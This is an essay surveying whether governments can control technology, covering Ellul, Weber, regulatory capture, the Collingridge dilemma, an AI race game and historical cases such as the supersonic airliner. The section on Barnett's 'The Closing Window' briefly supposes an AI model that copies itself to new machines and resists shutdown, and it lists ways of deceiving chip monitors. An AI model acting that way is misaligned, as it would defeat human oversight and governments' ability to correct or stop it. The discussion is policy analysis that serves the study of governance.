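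Winner first read the book in 1967, when he was both an anti-war demonstrator and an intern in the Pentagon's information office. He wrote "Ellul is far out!" beside that sentence. He recalls Berkeley students going home after a day of clashes with campus police to watch themselves on television. Ellul thought that this kind of protest was futile and tended to strengthen the state, because protesters looked for success in the same images that governments used.

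The civil rights marchers in Birmingham, Alabama, wanted cameras too. In 1963 newspapers and television showed the city's police turning dogs and fire hoses on them, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the next year. The pictures were one of several causes, but it would be strange to call the protest futile. Governments do not always control the images, either. Randal Marlin, a Canadian scholar of propaganda, points out in The Ellul Forum that American officials tried to make war heroes of two soldiers, Jessica Lynch and Pat Tillman, and had to back down when websites circulated evidence contradicting the official stories.

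### Ministers and the people who know

In a passage reprinted in The Ellul Forum, Ellul calls it "pure illusion" that citizens can control the state through a parliament that directs the administration, because a modern state is mainly an enormous bureaucracy. He served on Bordeaux's city council from October 1944 to April 1945 and came away convinced that elected members were at the mercy of committees and experts. He often missed the public meetings because the important decisions had already been made elsewhere.

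Max Weber had described the same weakness more precisely in *Economy and Society* (1922), where he compares the political master facing a trained official to a dilettante facing an expert. Officials increase this advantage by keeping what they know to themselves, and Weber regards the official secret as bureaucracy's own invention. Elsewhere he separates technical expertise from the information in the files. Hiring its own engineers gives a parliament the expertise but not the knowledge of what is in the ministry's papers.

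Because of that distinction, Weber urged in 1918 that the German parliament should have the right to hold inquiries, in which committees could question experts under oath with the department's officials present. He treated officials' power as a defect that institutions could reduce, whereas Ellul saw it as inherent in a technical state. Weber also held that businesses usually know more about their own field than officials do, because their survival depends on getting the facts right. A minister who wants to regulate an industry may therefore depend on officials who get their information from that industry.

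### Participation, and groups that refuse the state's gifts

Ellul did not think more participation would help. People who vote and join parties feel they are in control, but in his view they hand their decisions to somebody else. He was thinking partly of Seymour Martin Lipset, a sociologist at Berkeley, who had defended trade unions and similar bodies even when a few leaders ran them. Lipset argued that each might be undemocratic internally, but together they represented opposing interests and so kept society democratic. Winner recounts that Ellul mocked this argument, saying it described feudal society.

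The joke is partly fair, since barons did check kings. But a union member can resign or vote against the leaders far more easily than a serf could leave a lord.

Ellul's remedy was for people to form political, intellectual or artistic associations that owed the state nothing and could reject its pressures, its controls "and even its gifts". He called the resulting opposition "tension", and thought a society without it was dying. The groups mattered because they existed, and their purpose was not to extract particular decisions from the government. He advised people never to ask the state for help. According to Chastenet's essay in The Ellul Forum, Ellul was more hopeful in 1982, when he insisted that he had never said technique could not be mastered. He thought small computers might help self-governing groups coordinate their work.

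A group that asks the state for nothing cannot use the state's power against anyone else. For example, residents who want a factory to stop dumping waste in their river need an inspector or a court, even if they distrust both. Marlin agreed with Ellul that elections need an alert and organised public, but he had more faith in what democratic procedures could achieve. Marlin's position is more useful, because organised groups are important to the ordinary control of agencies.

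### Whether agencies respond to elected politicians

American political scientists of Ellul's time also noticed that Congress seldom inspected the agencies it had created, and many concluded that it had lost control of them. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) offered another explanation in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. Congress could act like a police patrol, checking a sample of what agencies do for violations. Or it could set up fire alarms, by giving citizens and interest groups the information, procedures and legal standing to complain when an agency harms them.

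They argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms. A patrol spends most of its time on decisions nobody objects to and misses many that bother people. An alarm goes off where voters are unhappy, other people do the monitoring, and the legislator gets the credit for fixing the problem. So an empty hearing room may mean that Congress has lost interest, or that it is waiting for complaints. Under this theory, Ellul's independent groups could raise the alarms, provided they are willing to ask the state for help.

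The argument was mainly theoretical. A weakness of alarms is that they work best for organised people who know they have been harmed and by whom. A trucking company notices at once when a regulator changes its rates, but a patient may never learn that an agency approved a drug on poor evidence.

In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman tested whether political events changed the behaviour of seven US agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration. They tracked outputs such as inspections and enforcement actions through the late Carter and early Reagan years, then checked whether each series shifted after an event such as a new agency head, a budget change, a new law or a hostile hearing in Congress.

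All seven agencies responded to political change. Appointments had the most effect, and in five of the seven cases output changed soon after the agency's leadership did. Budgets, legislation, reorganisations and signals from Congress mattered less. These results are evidence against the claim that bureaus carry on as before when ministers change. The method also comes fairly close to Dahl's subtraction, because it uses an agency's earlier behaviour to estimate what the agency would have done without the political change.

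The study leaves much open. Output is a poor guide to results, because an agency can double its inspections without making anything safer. Reagan's appointees also mostly wanted less regulation, and stopping factory inspections is easier than building a competent inspectorate. Wood's earlier study of the Environmental Protection Agency's clean air enforcement, published in 1988, found that an agency with enough resources and commitment could resist presidential control. At times the EPA's enforcement moved in the opposite direction from what such control would predict.

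Elected politicians can therefore change how hard an agency works at its job. That is real control, but we can't infer from it whether they understand the job well enough to give the agency a better one.

### What is left when attention fades

Ellul's account of the news predicts that governments will respond to a story while it lasts and lose interest afterwards. In a 2002 study, the communication researcher Itzhak Yanovitzky compared US news coverage of drunk driving between 1978 and 1995 with the attention policymakers gave the issue. He found that their attention rose and fell with the coverage.

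But the burst of attention led to a 1984 law that withholds part of the federal highway money from any state that lets people under 21 buy alcohol. Every state had complied by 1988, and the law is still in force decades after the subject left the front pages. By Ellul's standard this was a real decision, because there were other options and the law has lasted.

The effect of the coverage is harder to establish. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a campaign group founded in 1980, was lobbying legislators while supplying journalists with stories, so legislators and journalists may both have been reacting to the campaigners. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg avoided this kind of problem in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), which examined about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002. The United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided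 with the Olympic Games or other big news. The Olympics do not affect how severe a disaster is, so the most likely explanation is that they reduced news coverage of the disaster and that officials responded to the coverage.

Disaster relief is a favourable case for Ellul's argument because governments can grant it quickly and at their own discretion. A law needs drafting, votes and money, so a slow news day will rarely decide whether it passes. Coverage seems to strongly influence when governments act. How long the effect lasts depends on whether somebody has a bill ready while people are still paying attention.

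### A quiet public record

Fire alarms and news coverage both depend on failures becoming visible. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, worries that digital administration, especially AI systems, may hide them. The title refers to the ministers of imperial China. Emperors had the final say but couldn't read everything that came to the court. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past the slow civil service. The eunuchs gained the power to prioritize some reports and delay others, and their office eventually became more powerful than the chancellor's.

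An AI system that selects documents and drafts decisions could acquire a similar position even if it has no goals of its own. Suppose an official has forty benefit cases to finish in a day and a fluent draft for each. Signing a draft takes a minute, while rebuilding the case from the original records takes an afternoon. The official keeps the authority to decide but gradually stops using it. The official then resembles Ellul's minister and Weber's dilettante, except that software does part of the experts' work.

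Niu tests one consequence, that governments with more digital services will have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, using data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. The main outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from news reports and other public sources, recorded any incident in a country in a given year. The main explanatory variable is the country's score the year before on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which measures how extensive and sophisticated a government's online services are. The models compare each country with itself over time and allow for a general trend.

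As predicted, a rise of 0.1 in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident. This estimate is based on 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The result from a second model is significant at that level, but it uses only six of the ten countries because the model has to exclude any country that had an incident every year or never had one.

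Niu also reports no clear relation between digital services and the number of incidents per head in years with at least one recorded incident, and takes this as a sign that digital services affect whether failures come to light more than how many occur. But the model behind this result should exclude years without incidents, and it uses the same 80 observations as the main model, so it is unclear what it measures. The United Nations also publishes its index only every second year, so the 80 observations contain less independent information than they appear to.

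Niu warns that the exercise is only a "plausibility probe", a check on whether an idea deserves a proper test. The data cannot rule out that a well-run administration might have a quiet record because it catches mistakes early. Two scandals show that the more worrying explanation is at least possible. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove the debts wrong. In the Netherlands, rigid enforcement and weak safeguards produced systematic errors in childcare benefits. Both countries scored very highly for digital government, and in both the harm built up for a long time before politicians responded. These failures did eventually come to light, however, and researchers cannot count the ones that were never detected.

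### Registers before rights

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the American political scientist Murray Edelman explained how a law can calm the public without doing much else. People with a diffuse worry, say about monopolies, want to know that somebody is dealing with it. A statute with a stern title and a new commission reassures them, and they stop watching. The regulated companies keep watching because they have money at stake, and they try to influence how officials apply the law. As a result, the tangible benefits go to organised groups like these rather than to the public. Later writers call such measures symbolic policy.

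An observer can check Edelman's account, unlike much of Ellul's, by asking what a regulated body has to do differently the day after a law takes effect, and who can make it comply. The answer may change, since a symbolic law sometimes gets a budget and a determined enforcer years later.

Of the federal government's rules for its own use of AI, the one that has lasted best only requires agencies to list their systems. *Between Niti and Nyaya* traces how the rules changed. In December 2020 agencies had to start making inventories of their AI systems. A 2024 memorandum also required them to tell people when AI was in use and to offer a chance to opt out, human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept the inventories, human oversight and appeal, but dropped the notice and opt-out requirements.

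*Between Niti and Nyaya* examines what a person could do if a state AI system contributed to a wrong decision, focusing mainly on North Carolina. The researchers interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after it released an AI roadmap in July 2026. They also read 49 official and related documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina.

A resident could do very little under the AI rules themselves. State agencies already had to keep inventories of their systems, and an executive order of September 2025 required cabinet agencies to set up oversight teams. Agencies also had to notify people who might be affected by AI, but under the same policy nobody can enforce this duty against the state. The researchers found no rule in force that gave people a specific right to challenge or correct a decision because of the AI's part in it. Some of the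 roadmap's 25 recommendations move in that direction, but all 25 are advisory, and one council member contrasted them with the mandates in the budget.

Residents who lose public assistance still have an older right to appeal to the county, then to the state, then to a court. But without a right to notice, they may not know that AI took part in the decision and would have little reason to ask about it, which weakens the appeal.

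The order in which these measures arrived has an innocent explanation: staff were short, and a governor can do only so much without the legislature, where two bills with enforcement provisions had sat in committee since 2025. Some interviews fit Edelman's account better. One member described the aim as "making sure every North Carolinian felt protected", and another heard more often from vendors than from constituents. These interviews are suggestive, but they don't show that vendors gained from the missing rights. The researchers also interviewed no residents, so they cannot say whether anybody feels reassured.

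They call the danger "legitimacy before protection" and say they have not shown that it is happening. The roadmap's dates provide a way to test for it. A public feedback channel is due in December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions in March 2027, and a progress report in June 2027. If the state is proceeding in stages, feedback should reach an official with the power to act, the disclosures should include instructions for appealing, and the legislature should take up matching bills in its 2027 session. If officials instead cite the inventories as proof that people are safe, or as a reason to leave the bills in committee, a staff shortage will no longer be a sufficient explanation.

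## Competition, timing and business power as limits on the state

A government could correct every fault that Ellul found in the modern state, with ministers who understand the files and voters who pay attention, and still fail to restrain a technology. A rival country might adopt the technology anyway, the government might learn of the harm too late, or it might depend for jobs and tax revenue on the companies it wants to regulate. These arguments rest on ordinary assumptions about states and firms rather than on Ellul's account of technique, so they are easier to test than his and mostly harder to dismiss.

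### Rivals who adopt first

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that competition between groups explains much of what writers such as Ellul attributed to technology itself. He called this explanation military-economic adaptationism. A group that uses a new technology well gains an advantage. Other groups can ignore the technology for a while, but if the adopters can conquer or undersell them, they must adopt it too or lose resources to the groups that did. Eventually nearly every surviving group uses the technology, including groups that never wanted it.

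In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that technology opens a door and competition "forces us through". By then he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the competitors.

His argument partly reconciles Ellul with the social constructivists. Historians who study bicycle makers closely find people arguing and choosing, and they are right at that scale. Over centuries, though, choices that badly weaken a group tend not to last, because the group loses its independence. Victorian cyclists were free to accept or reject the high-wheeler, but an army that kept its pikes after its neighbours bought muskets would soon have switched to muskets or been conquered.

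The argument from competition applies only where refusing a technology puts a country at a disadvantage and rivals can exploit the refusal. A country that bans facial recognition in its schools gives its neighbours almost no advantage, so competition does not justify failing to pass such a ban.

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* tests a related idea, that when a few states hold most of the power, the others have less reason to compete. It covers twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008, and uses population, military strength, energy use and steel production to measure how concentrated power was among states each year. When concentration was one standard deviation below its average, use of the technologies per person grew by about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26 per cent.

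The result is less solid than the 82,567 observations suggest, because concentration has a single value each year for the whole world, so the study in effect compares 188 years. Changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption, which supports the theory, but something else that changed over the same decades, such as openness to trade, could have produced that order. The study measures the spread of existing technologies rather than the invention of new ones. Milner and Solstad say their theory may fit cutting-edge technology less well, because states that have it try to keep it from others.

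The study also supports the opposite view, that states have often been able to hold technology back and did so more when they felt safe. Milner and Solstad start from research showing that governments often slow new technologies to protect established industries. They cite an estimate that lobbying by such industries accounts for half the observed variation in how technologies with older competitors spread. In their account, rivalry with other states gives leaders a reason to overrule these interests.

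### A race between two states

A small game shows how much the conclusion depends on the circumstances. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to race towards a powerful AI system or hold back. The payoffs are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. So both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and two governments can end up in it without either being foolish or corrupt.

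Now suppose the two states agree to hold back and admit inspectors. The inspectors find a secret programme with probability q before it gives any advantage, after which the other state races too and both get 1. A state that cheats can expect

4(1 − q) + 1q = 4 − 3q

Holding back has a payoff of 3, so cheating is the worse choice once q, the chance that inspectors catch a secret programme, is above one third. If they catch half of all secret programmes, the expected payoff from cheating is only 2.5.

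Inspection can make restraint possible, but it does not guarantee it. With q at one half, a state that holds back while the other cheats expects 0.5, which is worse than the 1 it would get by racing. A should therefore hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If the inspectors catch nine programmes in ten, A should hold back even if it sees only about a 6 per cent chance that B will. Good inspection reduces the need for trust, which may be why the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of nuclear sites under the START treaties while trusting each other very little.

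Inspections also have to catch more cheating when the prize is larger. If a successful cheat gets 10 instead of 4, inspectors have to catch more than seven programmes in nine. Governments that expect the first country with very advanced AI to dominate the others think the prize is this large. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters so much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* discusses his view that the economic balance between the United States and China will depend mainly on how well each spreads AI through its economy over decades. If Ding is right, a secret head start is worth less and weaker inspections would be enough. But each country would also have a strong reason to adopt AI widely, which would make AI harder to restrict later.

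In the game, the same two states with the same wishes can reach opposite results, so rivalry alone does not make restraint impossible. But we can't learn from any game which payoffs Washington and Beijing face, or whether inspectors could find a hidden training run. The game also treats each state as a single person, so it leaves out the companies that build the technology.

### Acting before the harm is known

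Even a government without rivals has to know what it wants to prevent. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in England, argued that governments usually learn this too late. People can easily change a technology early on, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are clear, change is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car, which a government could easily have changed how people built and used in 1908, when nobody could foresee the effects of exhaust fumes on cities or of lead in petrol.

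Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many people who cite the Collingridge dilemma stop there, although Collingridge went on to offer a remedy. He thought forecasting a new technology's effects was hopeless, so he looked for ways to make late correction cheaper. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and the mistake does little damage before they correct it. He advised governments to keep several options open, prefer small units to huge ones and avoid projects with high fixed costs. A town with twenty small generators can replace a bad design one machine at a time, whereas a town with one nuclear power station has to live with its mistake or write off the whole investment.

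Collingridge also listed warning signs: long construction times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, the space shuttle, big irrigation schemes and prefabricated tower blocks. Such projects can be cheap to run if everything goes well but very expensive to correct if it doesn't.

Croy identified a problem with this advice. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, which would make the spending a waste, and someone looking for a cure for AIDS may reasonably accept less flexibility to find one sooner. Croy's more modest advice is to keep at least some corrigible options among those under development, and to rely more on prediction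 as experience accumulates. He notes that people in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars.

Croy is right that nobody can calculate the correct amount in advance, but people can often tell which of two options would be easier to undo. For example, a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall published weights. People can see that difference without forecasting the model's effects, though they would need a forecast to decide whether publishing is worth the risk.

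The dilemma also varies between technologies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, separates what regulators know from what they can do and examines each case by case. It finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people and politicians respond to an innovation, or when they come from broad, poorly defined capabilities, and both are true of general-purpose AI. Some past ignorance was also avoidable. Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, was also a medical adviser to the company that sold the lead additive for petrol. His findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure, as Genus and Stirling recall. Governments were late to act on lead partly because they had so few independent experts to consult.

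### Why large systems are hard to redirect

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, explained why late control is so difficult. He argued that a technical system gains *momentum* as it grows, because it acquires factories that owners have paid for, engineers with particular skills, and suppliers and customers who have arranged their business around it. In his account, society shapes a system while it is young, but the system does more to shape society as it matures. Collingridge's warning signs closely match the sources of this momentum.

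Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. BASF had learned to make ammonia by combining gases under very high pressure, and during the First World War it built large plants to supply explosives. After the war it had costly equipment and engineers skilled in high-pressure chemistry, who used the method to make methanol and then to turn coal into petrol. By the early 1930s IG Farben, which BASF had joined, had invested heavily in synthetic petrol that cost far more than imported fuel. In December 1933 the Nazi government signed a contract guaranteeing IG Farben a price and a market for it.

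This is momentum, but a government could have ended it by letting the project fail. The Nazi government rescued the project because it wanted a domestic supply of fuel. Hughes thought that people could still control large systems, but that changing their direction took more force as they grew, just as a lorry takes more force to stop than a bicycle.

Dafoe's argument makes early control look less promising than Collingridge's. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that people probably overstate how much early choices lock in a technology's later path. If competition keeps favouring whatever works best, a design that a government chose early will last only if it performs about as well as the alternatives or if the same rule binds rivals. Otherwise, a foreign competitor will build and sell a better version. A government that wants safer AI can therefore expect its early choices to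 last longer if the safeguards have little effect on price or performance.

### Governments that need investment

Collingridge took much of his preference for small, reversible steps from the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, who also wrote about why governments so often accommodate business. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom observed that in a market economy company managers decide where to build, what to produce and how many people to employ. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it usually can't order the company to invest, so it has to make investment attractive. A government that fails at this is likely to lose the next election.

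Lindblom took this further in a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*. If a new rule lowers expected profits, companies invest less and some people lose their jobs. Nobody has to plan this as a punishment, because each manager is responding to the figures. Officials know it will happen, so they drop many reforms before anyone lobbies against them. For example, an energy minister might want to limit the electricity that data centres use, but never send the proposal to the cabinet because construction jobs could go to another country. This is the structural power of business, and counting lobbyists' meetings with the minister would not detect it.

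That makes the theory hard to test, because lobbying can be taken as evidence of power, but so can its absence, since companies may be so powerful that they don't need to lobby. Researchers can get around this, as Dahl's professor suggested, by checking whether officials act differently when companies become more or less able to withhold investment.

The political scientist David Vogel made such a comparison over time. He argued in the 1980s that the political power of American business rose and fell too much for its privileged position to explain the changes. From the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, Congress passed a series of environmental, safety and consumer laws that large industries opposed. Business regained much of its influence later in the 1970s, when the economy was weak and companies were better organised. Lindblom could answer that the poor economy had made officials more afraid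 of losing investment. That is a fair answer, but it means that the market, which he compared to a prison, constrains governments more at some times than at others and sometimes leaves them free to act against the wishes of business.

Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in 2002 that the structural power of business depends on whether companies can leave. Before the New Deal of the 1930s, American states made most social policy and feared losing employers to their neighbours. Once the federal government acted, a company could no longer escape regulation by moving to another state. On this reasoning, California should find it harder than the federal government to impose costs on a frontier AI developer, because the developer can build its next data centre in Texas but can hardly give up the whole American market.

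A national government may still hesitate, because the competition that Dafoe describes gives AI companies more influence. If ministers believe that the country's security depends on staying ahead of a rival, they will worry about weakening a leading company even if it can't leave. The company also has a strong incentive to encourage this belief.

### Regulators who serve an industry

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. A state can do what a company can't do alone, such as keep out competitors, fix prices or hold back a substitute product. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and money. Like Edelman, Stigler expected the industry to watch the regulator more closely than the public does, but his reason was that each customer loses too little to make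 watching worthwhile.

One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares. It had not let any new company into the main long-distance business since its creation in 1938. He also studied the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier loads if they had many farm lorries, or if their railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from lorries. Concern about road damage explained some of the limits, but the pattern suggested that farmers and railways had influenced them too.

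Regulatory capture, like Winner's reverse adaptation, is different from a lack of state power. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out for four decades, though it did so to benefit the existing ones. Stigler's evidence therefore supports the view that governments can affect an industry.

Events soon cast doubt on the theory. In 1978 Congress passed a law that opened the airlines to competition and provided for the Board's abolition, and in 1980 it loosened control of road freight despite opposition from most large hauliers and their trade union. Sam Peltzman, an economist who had extended Stigler's theory, reviewed the decade's deregulation in 1989. He argued that regulation had become less valuable in some industries as it raised their costs, but admitted the theory did not explain every case well. Capture is best seen as something that can happen to an agency and that politicians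 can sometimes end.

The theory gives a reason to check which companies a proposed AI rule would keep out of the market. Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block dangerous models would bind his own company, Anthropic, but it might also impose costs that Anthropic could afford and a small competitor could not. His support is consistent with both self-interest and honest concern, so the details of the rule are more informative than speculation about his motives. An exemption for small models, for example, would make the self-interested explanation less likely.

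### How the option of restraint could disappear

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) combines these arguments and applies them to AI. Barnett, who is not the Mechanize co-founder of the same surname, asks whether governments could still stop frontier development if they became convinced that continuing it was too dangerous. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restraint, so his conclusion suits his employer, just as the opposite conclusion suits the founders of Mechanize.

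His test is whether states could ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes the limit less effective, and check one another's compliance. The plan focuses on training because it is much easier to detect than running a model. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train, but only a few to run.

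He then lists fifteen developments, which he calls pathways, that could make this system unworkable, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Untracked existing chips; untracked new production | Ways of deceiving chip monitors |
| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new AI methods and longer running times | Training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research | |
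| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can operate without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

A company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that no copy survived. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. If the model could also copy itself to new machines and resist attempts to shut it down, governments might have to consider measures as drastic as switching off the global internet, and Barnett doubts that even these would be enough.

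The ratings are his own judgements, and some readers will question them. He counts company influence as reversible, although by Lindblom's argument it would last as long as governments need the investment. In his table he rates untracked chips as difficult to recover, but elsewhere he writes that their wide spread might be effectively irreversible. Smuggling makes recovery harder because it leaves few records.

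More efficient algorithms would put the most pressure on his system. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is f, the time in years for a thousandfold fall is

t = log 1000 / log f

| Yearly factor | Years to a thousandfold fall | Years to a 100,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
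| 10 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

If the computing power needed for a model fell a thousandfold, one that once needed 100,000 GPUs would need 100 for the same length of time, and after a further hundredfold fall it would need one. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 GPUs from its power supply, but they can't search every office that might hold 100. At the slow end of the estimates, a government has time for a long treaty negotiation, while at the fast end it has less than one presidential term.

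The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes a constant rate. Researchers achieved the past gains while their companies were giving them increasing amounts of compute for experiments, so a limit on compute would probably slow the gains. Barnett's proposed restrictions on research might slow them too. On the other hand, if AI systems learn to do AI research themselves, interviewing human researchers about their work would no longer reveal much. The calculation can show how long a fixed limit would hold at a given rate, but not what the future rate will be or how much compute a dangerous model would need.

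His argument also depends heavily on a broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous". It includes models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that would substantially help someone develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. He says that present systems do not qualify. A critic could reply that this definition will soon cover most good programming assistants, and that losing control of one would be far from a catastrophe. The critic could add that the same efficiency gains help the largest developers, who will use them to stay ahead of anyone with a hundred GPUs. If their models can defend against older ones, for example by improving computer security, governments could tolerate some leakage. This argument is much less convincing for biological weapons, where an attacker may need to succeed only once.

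Barnett also sets a high standard for control. He wants governments to be able to halt frontier development with great confidence, so his system has to be global and verifiable. A government that lost this power could still hold companies liable for harm, require tests from the largest developers and decide which uses to allow. He acknowledges that much of his plan matters less to governments that would accept less certainty. He mainly describes the loss of the power to stop a technology, which most governments use far less often than their powers to steer it and restrict its use.

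He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he recommends acting early. The problem resembles Collingridge's, and Croy's objection also applies, because nobody can say how much a government should give up to keep an option it may never use. Chip tracking and reporting duties are fairly cheap. Barnett's advice to sell fewer chips directly to small buyers, and to have them rent computing power from large, trackable companies, could have bigger drawbacks than it seems. It would make chips easier to monitor, but it would also make governments and smaller firms more dependent on a handful of cloud companies, some of which build frontier models themselves.

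## Historical cases of technologies that states stopped, slowed or failed to stop

Barnett fears that governments will lose the power to halt a technology. Six cases since the Second World War give some idea of how much of that power they had to begin with. In each case a government chose a policy instrument to achieve a goal, but something other than the government's actions might explain the result.

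### The American supersonic airliner

For most of the 1960s the US government wanted to build a supersonic passenger aircraft. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and in June 1963, just after Pan American Airways took options on six of them, President Kennedy announced a faster American rival. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, suggests that the officials involved knew the aircraft was premature but saw no way to withdraw from the competition.

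Kennedy told Congress that three things might justify ending the supersonic airliner project: technical failure, poor economics and sonic booms that the public would not tolerate. All three problems occurred. Boeing's design grew to 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target, and a heavier aircraft makes a louder boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. These were weaker than the booms engineers expected from the final design, yet more than 15,000 people complained. In 1969 two reviews that President Nixon had ordered were strongly against the airliner, but he went ahead with it.

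Congress stopped the U.S. supersonic transport by refusing to fund it. In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against further money. House and Senate negotiators restored the funding, but the Senate then blocked their compromise, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023) recounts. On 18 March 1971 the House also voted against the project, by 218 to 204 and then by 215 to 204 on a roll call, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. The League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971) gives the sum at stake as $134 million.

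Nixon lobbied hard before the Senate voted again. According to Time's *How the SST Died*, he wrote to Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine that he was cancelling the closure of a naval shipyard on her state's border. She showed the letter to reporters. On 24 March the Senate refused, by 51 to 46, to restore the money. The House reversed itself in May by 201 to 195, but a week later the Senate struck the $85.3 million by 58 to 37, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. By then the government had spent nearly a billion dollars.

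The American airliner might well have failed anyway. Concorde's developers hoped to sell more than 100 aircraft, but only 14 entered passenger service (Thibault 2019, *Concorde*). The production aircraft cost £654 million, of which the two governments recovered £278 million from the airlines, according to *Concorde History*. *The Other SSTs*, in Invention & Technology, concludes that the American decision was easy on financial grounds.

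The votes suggest that poor economics alone did not end the project. The economics had been poor from the start, and the institute that supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal had found no economic case for the aircraft, yet Congress funded it by large majorities until 1969. By 1971 the project had organised opponents, and its poor economics made it easy for them to attack. William Shurcliff, a scientist, had built a campaign group of about 4,000 members in his spare time, and environmentalists had made the aircraft an issue in the 1970 elections.

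Congress never prohibited the airliner, and Boeing could have continued with its own money. It was the FAA that banned civil supersonic flight over American land, in 1973. The ban closed off routes that Concorde might have used, so Concorde's losses do not by themselves prove that supersonic travel could never be profitable. On 2 July 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a noise standard, as DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026) explains. The US Department of Transportation says that pilots can now fly supersonically without the boom reaching the ground. If the rule becomes final, the ban will have lasted more than fifty years and ended only after engineers dealt with the government's main objection.

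### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a method called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to pause until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody complied.

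According to Time's *Doomsday*, the pause covered only experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that depended on the risk of each experiment.

The government acted mainly after that, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued guidelines in June 1976. Researchers doing risky experiments had to use special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and a university that ignored the rules could lose its grants. Companies did not have to comply. Congress considered extending the rules to them but never did. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by 1982 American regulators had approved insulin from engineered bacteria.

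The government wanted the research to continue safely, and it did. The whole episode probably delayed the field by two or three years at most. But the moratorium is weak evidence that anyone can stop a technology. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the pause lasted only about seven months, and the scientists had good reason to regulate themselves before Congress did. Fears also faded as scientists gained experience, so nobody found out whether the rules would have held if the work had proved both dangerous and very profitable.

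### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument that a rival will never see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

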